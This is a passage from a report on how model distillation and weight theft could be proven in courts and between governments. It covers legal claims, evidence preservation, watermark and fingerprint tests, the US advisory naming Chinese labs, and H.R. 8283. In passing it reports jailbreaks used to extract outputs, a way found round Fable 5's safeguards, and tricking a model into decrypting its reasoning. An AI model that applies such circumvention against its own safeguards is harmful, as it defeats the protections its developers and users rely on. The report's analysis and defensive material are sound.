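| Breach of terms | The defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, causing a loss | Account records and traffic logs, plus a test of the student if the broken term concerns training |
| Trade-secret misappropriation | The information was valuable because it was secret, the owner took reasonable care of it, and the defendant improperly acquired, used or disclosed it | For weights, intrusion records and a fingerprint or weight comparison; for distillation, traffic logs and a test of the student |
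| Copyright infringement | The claimant owns the copyright in an original work, and the defendant copied protected parts of it | Copied code or long passages of identical text |
| Computer misuse or fraud | The defendant had no authority to use the system, or obtained money or property by deception | Stolen keys, false identities and login records |
| Unfair competition, as in the Beijing case | The defendant dishonestly harmed a competitive interest that the law protects | A comparison of the two models, and the defendant's lack of development records |

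### Breach of terms

Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the distillation they detected had broken their terms of service. Some terms are easier to enforce than others. OpenAI forbids customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and proving a breach requires evidence about training. But logs and payment records may be enough to prove that a customer lied about who they were.

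The provider also has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms. If a transfer station opened the accounts, the laboratory that used them may never have accepted the terms. A developer who bought a dataset of the teacher's answers has not accepted them either. The provider must then prove its loss, which is difficult when the distiller paid for every answer.

Sometimes the parties agree on how the data was used and dispute only whether the contract allowed it. Fastcase, a legal publisher, ended Alexi's licence to its data and sued the company in 2025. Proskauer reports that Alexi acknowledged using the data to generate legal research memos with its AI models but said the agreement allowed this. A technical test showing that Alexi had used the data would add little to such a case.

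### Trade secrets

Private model weights easily qualify as trade secrets under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A fingerprint in a rival's model would be strong evidence that the rival had used the weights. Published weights aren't secret, so a complaint about a relabelled open-weight model would probably depend on the model's licence.

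Distillation is a harder case because the law allows reverse engineering, which includes buying a product and studying how it works. A distiller can argue that it did this. The provider can reply that the secret is what the model has learned, and that it offered customers only controlled access to this.

The provider could cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be an improper way of acquiring a trade secret, even though anyone could request a quote. But the quotes came from an existing database, whereas a language model writes new answers. The law firm Beck Reed Riden found no published decision directly on distillation.

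On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical, alleging that extracting data from a generative AI system was trade-secret misappropriation and breach of contract, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. DRI's *Defending the Algorithm* (2026) lists the case among the first to raise such questions.

Evidence that an employee took a secret doesn't prove that their new employer used it. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that two xAI engineers had copied confidential files around the time they accepted jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, then dismissed xAI's revised complaint for good in June. By then, xAI mainly alleged that one engineer had revealed its training methods in a recruitment presentation. The judge held that passively receiving a secret doesn't count as acquiring it. OpenAI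 then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

An owner who knows from a decoy alarm or a marked copy that an employee took its weights would face the same problem. Finding the owner's fingerprint in the new employer's model would supply the missing evidence. The owner can run a black-box test before suing, which would also help because Judge Lin said that claimants must investigate the facts before they file.

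Courts also accept indirect evidence of use. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a case in which a judge let the claim proceed because Autodesk's software and a rival's had identical bugs. In another, an expert testified that a start-up could not have developed its self-driving technology independently in the ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. Shared mistakes like those of Llama3-V and MiniCPM would be similar evidence. Fast development is weaker evidence in AI, because many companies improve quickly without stealing anything.

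A company that collected millions of answers may say that it used them only to check its own model. Traffic logs can't easily disprove this, but a watermark in the company's finished model can, because comparing answers with the teacher's would not put it there. Testimony can also help. In *Musk v. Altman*, an unrelated case, Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He also said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

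A start-up that builds on somebody else's distilled model is liable under the Act only if it knew or had reason to know that the secret had been improperly obtained. Publishing an accusation might therefore weaken the defence of anyone who starts using the model afterwards.

### Copyright

Copyright law is poorly suited to distillation cases. US law requires a human author, and Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, considers this a decisive obstacle to claims over a model's outputs. The student model also learns the teacher's behaviour and seldom repeats its text word for word. Providers' terms commonly give customers any rights in the answers, which weakens the provider's position further.

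Thomson Reuters had a better claim against Ross Intelligence, which had used content from Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw, to build a competing search engine. Human editors had written the disputed material. In February 2025 a judge rejected Ross's fair use defense, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* (2025) reports. An appeals court later ruled against Ross too, but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

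US copyright law also forbids circumventing technical protections. According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025), a New York judge held in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid, was not circumvention. Tricking a model into decrypting its reasoning, as in OpenAI's July case, looks much more like circumvention. But this rule protects access to copyrighted works, so OpenAI would still need to show that the reasoning was copyrighted.

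### Computer misuse and fraud

Claims about unauthorised access don't require testing a student model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a proxy service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Customers had used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent. Microsoft's case depended on the stolen keys, so it didn't need to show that anybody had trained a model. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and CNAS cites this spread as an example of how hard such services are to shut down.

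CNAS thinks a distiller who opens an account under a false name may be committing wire fraud, or unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even without stealing anyone's key. Wire fraud is a crime, so a company can't sue for it directly. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it held that a police officer had not broken it by searching a database for a forbidden purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A customer with a valid account who trains on the model's answers could make a similar argument.

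The argument is weaker once the provider has told a company to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A provider that has identified a distiller should therefore close the accounts and also send a dated letter withdrawing permission. Any later account opened for the same company would be much better evidence of unauthorised access.

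### Douyin's win in Beijing

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced a filter that turned people's faces into cartoons in real time. Yiruike launched a very similar filter in its B612 app 50 days later. Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters (weights) of Douyin's model.

*科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases from the Beijing Communist Party committee's rule-of-law office, reports that technical experts in the court case compared the models and found that their structures, activation functions and the data in their convolutional layers (which detect visual patterns) were highly similar. The cartoons also had the same flaws. Yiruike said that an outside contractor had developed its filter independently, but Yiruike did not produce adequate records of the design, training or tuning.

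The court considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the two models were, and whether Yiruike could show that it had developed its own model independently. According to the official summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, these factors together made it "highly probable" that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly. Douyin had asked for more than 5 million yuan and received 1.5 million in damages and 100,000 for its costs.

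The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025. The court protected the model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, but not under copyright law, as China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* explains. Genius had also brought an unfair competition claim, but US copyright law barred it.

The Beijing case involved copied parameters, so it doesn't establish that distillation is unlawful. The Beijing casebook also warns judges not to apply Article 2 too broadly, and says they should accept similarities that result from public research or legitimate improvements. If a Chinese court took the same approach to the dispute over Huawei's Pangu, Huawei's training records could matter more than the correlation of 0.927.

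### Preparing the evidence

Before releasing the model, the owner should publish the hash described earlier for backdoor fingerprints. The hashed file should also include any watermark keys, the test software, and a long random string so that nobody can discover a short prompt by hashing guesses. A hash doesn't show when it was created, so the owner needs a signed timestamp from an independent service or a notary. To prevent false ownership claims, the service should keep a list of every commitment the owner makes, including those the owner never uses.

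The provider can protect its traffic logs by hashing each day's file, storing a copy where ordinary staff can't change it, and recording everyone who handles it. Under US evidence rules, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy's hash matches the original, so the provider usually doesn't have to call a technician to testify. A matching hash proves only that the copy is accurate, so the provider must still show that the software recorded the right account and the exact reply.

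An owner who tests a suspect model should preserve the version tested. This is easy with an open-weight model, since anyone can download and hash the files. A company can replace a model behind an API without telling anyone, so the tester should save every prompt and reply with the date, settings and model name. Ideally, an independent expert would run the test, because the owner's staff could be accused of leaving out unfavourable answers.

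The owner can then demand that the other company preserve its weights, earlier versions, training data and internal messages. Sending the demand before the first test would give the company a chance to block the test, but waiting too long risks losing the best evidence. In the WeRide case, the judge ruled against several defendants because they had destroyed evidence.

If the claim survives a motion to dismiss, the claimant can seek the training records through disclosure (called discovery in the United States). An expert could search the training data for the exact replies in the provider's logs. Finding them would be better proof of training than any p-value. Supplier contracts and download records might show whether the developer collected the replies itself or bought them. The expert could also run the reference-based test if given an earlier version of the student, and more sensitive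 watermark tests if given access to the weights.

A black-box test may therefore be most useful for getting the claimant as far as disclosure. Disclosure is less useful against a foreign company that ignores the proceedings. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden, says that so much distillation happens outside the United States that it would be "very challenging to address it through a U.S. court".

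### Letting others check a secret

The defendant needs to see the secret prompts to check whether innocent models give the same responses. But reading the prompts out in open court would let anyone with a stolen copy block them.

The simplest solution is to reveal only some of the fingerprints. The owner can build a Merkle tree by hashing each fingerprint separately, then hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To prove later that one of 1,024 fingerprints was on the original list, the owner reveals it along with ten other hashes. Anyone can recalculate the published hash from these, and the other 1,023 fingerprints stay secret. The court or a neutral expert should pick the fingerprints at random, because an owner who chose them could test them all privately and reveal only those that worked.

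Partial disclosure is harder with a watermark, because one key may mark billions of answers. A provider could use a different key each month, or for each group of suspected accounts, and disclose only the relevant one.

A neutral expert can protect both companies' secrets. US judges can appoint an expert, and can allow only outside lawyers and specialists to see confidential material. The expert could receive the fingerprints from the owner and the weights from the defendant, run the agreed test on a machine with no internet connection, and report only the results. Toner suggests a similar arrangement for safety audits, with auditors working in an AI company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement.

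Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the expert. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The owner of a fingerprint could use one to prove that secret prompts on its dated list produce the planted responses in a particular open-weight model. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. If a company runs the suspect model behind an API, the proof can't hide the prompts from that company, because its servers have to read them. The proof also doesn't show that innocent models wouldn't give the same responses, so the owner would still need a fair random draw or suitable controls.

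### A watermark test under US evidence rules

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that judges can consider, including whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it.

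Suppose an expert uses Chang and colleagues' *Watermark Basins* test and finds that the provider's real key ranks first among 1,000 keys, which gives a p-value of 0.001. The expert can cite the paper's tests on 1,200 student models for each context length. The defence would reply that students based on models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base are much smaller than a leading commercial model. The paper is also only two months old, so specialists have had little time to criticise it. The method's newness wouldn't automatically exclude the evidence from a federal court, but some state courts, including New York's, still require a method to be generally accepted by specialists.

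The error rate would probably cause the most argument, because the p-value of 0.001 holds only on average over randomly drawn keys, and the provider's own key might produce false positives more often. To show that the rate for that key is no more than 0.1 per cent, the provider would have to test about 3,000 innocent models without a false alarm, and there may not be that many suitable, independently trained models.

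The expert should report both the p-value and the rate measured for that key, and tell the jury that neither is the probability that the defendant is innocent. A judge could reasonably admit the conclusion that the model had learned from marked text but exclude any claim that the test proved deliberate distillation. The case for admitting that conclusion is stronger if the expert fixed the prompts, sampling settings and threshold in advance.

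Chain and Hash would be easier to defend on this point, because the expert could calculate the odds of a false match without testing thousands of unrelated models. This holds only if the owner didn't search for a convenient set of questions.

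## Using the results between governments

A government can act against a foreign developer without taking it to court, by protesting through diplomats, restricting the developer's access to chips or freezing its assets. The United States has publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation since April 2026, and China has rejected the accusations. The two sides have argued mostly about traffic, intelligence and trade, and hardly at all about tests of finished models.

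### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum called NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo said the government had information indicating that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling US models on an industrial scale. Asia Times quotes the memo as saying they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", along with jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Kratsios made a stronger claim in a remark quoted by The Next Web, saying the US "has evidence" of the campaigns.

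Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier, so the memorandum may have drawn on the company's figures. If it did, the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

Kratsios accepted that distillers can't reproduce everything a US model can do, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his complaint that they can release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost, and may remove safeguards in the process. The memorandum promised to share intelligence with US companies and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US think tank IAPS, calls for specific accountability measures and a policy on distillers' access to advanced chips.

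The State Department then took up the accusation in a cable to its diplomats. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

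### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 15 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. A week later Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling US models, including Claude Fable 5, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

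A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government then temporarily imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. It probably became available again on 1 July. Moonshot may therefore have first had access to Fable as early as 36 days before K3's release, rather than 14.

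Even 36 days is very short for training a model of that size from scratch, so K3 can't have gotten most of its abilities from Fable. But fine-tuning comes at the end of training and uses far less data. By the estimates cited earlier for Anthropic's February case, an average exchange contained at least 9,000 tokens. At that length, about 710,000 exchanges would match the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests on its busiest day. Moonshot could therefore have fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers in the time available, but the dates don't show that it did.

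OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot, but the campaign's known peak came on 24 and 25 July, after K3's release. Answers collected then could only have gone into a later model, so they don't support a claim that K3 was distilled.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and stated as fact that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

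The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the teacher models, the rough dates and the skills each company wanted. They don't reproduce any prompts, identify any accounts or report a test of a student model. The detailed public traffic figures and the links between accounts and laboratories come from the providers, mainly Anthropic. Anthropic described those links without publishing the underlying records.

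Some of the agencies' claims probably rest on intelligence. The skills on DeepSeek's list include "legal specialization optimization" and "coach/assistant capabilities", which sound more like a developer's project headings than categories a provider would find in its logs. The agencies also describe how the companies check answers for countermeasures, which happens after the text has left the provider's servers. The agencies may have seen internal documents or spoken to employees, but they may also have inferred these details from the prompts. A reader can't tell which, and the claim about the Chinese government's awareness is just as hard to assess.

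### Checking the advisory's dates

Release dates are among the few details that anyone can check. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve US models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It updated R1 once, on 28 May 2025, and published new versions of V3 until December 2025.

| Teacher listed | Public release | Original V3 or R1 | Updated R1 | Later V3 versions |
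|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025, depending on which model this means | Unclear | Possible | Possible |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| "GPT-4 Nano", probably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
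| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Impossible | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

At least nine of the twelve teachers came out after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions. In that case the claim about V3 could be true, but not the whole claim about R1, because four of the teachers are newer than even the updated R1. That reading also conflicts with the agencies' own dates, since nobody outside Anthropic could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025.

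The passage on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers that improved MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after M2 came out in October. They may again have meant a later version.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Developers can use it without faking an account or getting round a regional restriction. The agencies accuse the companies of extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities", but it is hard to describe training on this model's answers that way. The list also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that was far weaker than Moonshot's own K2 and would have been an odd choice of teacher. The name may be shorthand for a later model.

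The accusations may still be true despite these mistakes, which look as if somebody took a list of every US model a company had queried and attached it to that company's best-known products. In that case, the evidence of extraction could be good even though the statements about training were careless. But readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the document by the parts they can check, and several of those are wrong or badly worded. The advisory is reasonable grounds for investigating the six companies, but poor evidence that a particular teacher's answers were used to train a particular student.

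### China's reply

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer on 9 September (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It called distillation "a common practice", accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI.

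The ministry called the accusations groundless, which disputes the facts, and called distillation a common practice, which would be a defence even if the facts were true. Its statement didn't address any particular pair of teacher and student models, and it included no training records. Such records would have been the most useful reply, as they might have been for Yiruike in the Beijing court case.

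The ministry also said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. This shows that distillation is common, but the ministry itself describes China's open models as open to companies everywhere. Using them is like using GPT-oss-20b and differs from opening false accounts with a provider that refuses Chinese customers.

### Evidence from inside China

Since September, the most informative evidence has come from Chinese developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results on 17 November. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's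 Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

These papers are more direct evidence of training on another model's outputs than any statistical test could be, because the developers describe what they did and name the teacher and student models. They don't establish secrecy or fraud, and 10,750 examples is a tiny amount compared with the campaigns Anthropic reported. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't instruct companies to distil American models. Some readers might infer more government involvement than that from the agencies' phrase about government awareness.

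The review also does not settle how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Delays are a rough test of that disagreement. If a company relies on a teacher model's answers, blocking them should slow it down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and quotes an unnamed person who partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, this would be good evidence of dependence, but it is one anonymous account, and large models often run late for other reasons.

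### Why governments act on less than a court needs

A court decides whether somebody did something wrong in the past. A government deciding on an export restriction is trying to prevent harm, and may think that waiting for proof is itself dangerous. Suppose that restricting an innocent company would do harm F, and failing to restrict a guilty one would do harm M. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the probability of guilt is greater than

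F / (F + M).

If failing to act is four times as harmful as acting wrongly, the threshold for acting is only 20 per cent. A court would reject a claim with so little support. A government can easily set the threshold too low, because it worries mainly about the harm of failing to act, while a foreign company bears most of the harm of acting wrongly.

When a company challenges sanctions in a US court, the government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. The government's evidence must still be strong enough to satisfy the judge. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company after finding the evidence for it inadequate.

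Governments withhold sources for practical reasons. If the agencies quoted a memo from inside a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory could work out who had leaked it. If they published the pattern that revealed a campaign, the people running the next one would avoid it. Publishing traffic records would also expose other customers' prompts and a provider's trade secrets. These are good reasons for secrecy, but an agency with weak evidence could give the same ones, so secrecy shouldn't count as support for an accusation.

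### What a third country could check

A government in Brasília or Jakarta deciding whether to believe Washington could start by checking release dates and published papers, which costs almost nothing. It could also test the suspect models itself, since K3 and many of the others are open-weight. Running K3 is expensive but possible. Stored as 4-bit numbers, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would require about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips.

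Choosing a test is difficult. Claude's watermark can't show whether K3 was distilled from Fable, because Anthropic introduced it in August and K3 came out in July. Comparing weights doesn't detect distillation. The reference-based method could measure whether K3 is better than an earlier Kimi model at predicting Fable's answers in particular. But K3 is much larger and has a different training history, and the method failed on DeepSeek-R1's public students when it had only final answers. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from customers, so the investigators would need the company to supply some. They would also need to run the same comparison with other teachers, and with models whose developers are known not to have used Fable. Nobody appears to have published such a test of K3.

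A positive result would support only the training claim. It wouldn't show whether the Chinese government knew, or where Moonshot got its chips.

A company's account of its logs can show extraction and point to an organisation, which a test of the model can't do, but outsiders can't repeat the company's analysis. If ten governments endorse Anthropic's account after reading the same briefing, they are still relying on one source, whereas each laboratory that runs a published test on the same weights has a chance to find a mistake.

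The dispute over Huawei's Pangu shows the advantage of evidence that outsiders can test, because other researchers could try the anonymous accuser's statistic on unrelated models and find its weakness. Outsiders can't check a list of account names in a classified file this way. A reproducible test with a modest p-value may therefore deserve more trust than a confident statement about secret logs, at least as evidence of how a model was trained.

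A provider could narrow the gap by letting an auditor from a neutral country inspect its records. The auditor could choose accounts at random, compare the logs with hashes the provider had registered at the time, and ask a payment company or cloud host to confirm some details. Random selection matters as much as access, because the provider might otherwise show only its best cases.

### The bill and the other proposed responses

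The main legislative proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. As introduced, the bill would require the State Department to identify foreign extractors within 180 days and publish their names. It would also authorise the president to block their assets in the United States, and require a committee to vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, which restricts sales of US technology to listed companies.

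The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction to train or improve another model, where the person gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, the skills they target, the coordination among accounts, and how well the timing fits another model's development. They wouldn't need to test a student model or even show that one exists. An honest company that evaluated a rival's model heavily just before releasing its own could show several of these signs, but it would meet the definition only if it had also broken an access rule or the terms.

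Under the bill as introduced, any foreign company that carries out such an attack counts as an "entity of concern", so a French or Indian start-up could also face sanctions. The required vote on the Entity List covers only attacks after the first assessment. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February would therefore be too old to trigger a vote, though the president could still block the assets of the companies behind them. Training on GPT-oss-20b would not count as an attack, because the bill protects only closed models.

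The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the new work under the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031, and expects the penalties to affect very few additional people or companies (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). On 15 November, Hansen still urged Congress to pass the bill and the government to use the list (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

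The Commerce Department can list a company without the bill. Under existing rules, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted or may act against US security or foreign policy interests. Good traffic records and account links could meet that standard without any test of a model.

Other measures do not require proof that a model was stolen or distilled. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of US computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have also agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the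 annual defence bill. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a separate bill that would have the standards agency NIST help companies counter distillation.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | The US has protested; China has made no concrete commitments | No formal minimum, but other governments may want something they can check |
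| Public list of extractors | In H.R. 8283, which has passed committee | An official finding of extraction; purpose can be inferred from traffic |
| Blocking assets | In H.R. 8283 | The same finding |
| Entity List | Already possible, but no known listing over distillation | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts |
| Limits on chips and computing | One rule in force; more bills moving through Congress | None about distillation by a particular company |
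| NIST guidance | Proposed in October | None about a particular company |

Critics of H.R. 8283 think it requires too little evidence. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, describes objections that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. The report recommends limiting the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and publishing a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. Publishing a summary would have little downside, since it could give the dates, the number of accounts and the kinds of evidence without naming a source. It would probably also have exposed the advisory's date errors before publication.

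### What the accusers stand to gain

The Commerce Ministry's charge that Washington is protecting a monopoly can also be made on commercial grounds. Chinese developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic partly by offering capable models at much lower cost. Sanctions or chip restrictions would raise those costs, and an official accusation may put customers off even if no sanction follows. The US companies also control most of the evidence. Under H.R. 8283, they would write the terms whose breach can count as an attack, and they would advise the government on detecting attacks. The State Department couldn't publish their confidential information without permission.

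This is a good reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't show that the accusations are false. A company that has lost something valuable usually has an interest in saying so, and often only that company has the records. Accusing a distiller also hurts the provider, which gives up paying accounts and admits that its safeguards failed. OpenAI was noticeably cautious in July, linking only part of the activity to Moonshot even though a broader claim would have served its interests better.

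The US government has its own interest in alleging theft, because a complaint can be useful in trade talks, and it released NSTM-4 three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. China has an equally obvious interest in denying the complaint. On the narrow question of whether developers trained on US models' answers, the Chinese papers that Reuters found are more persuasive than either government's statements, because their authors had nothing to gain from falsely reporting such training.
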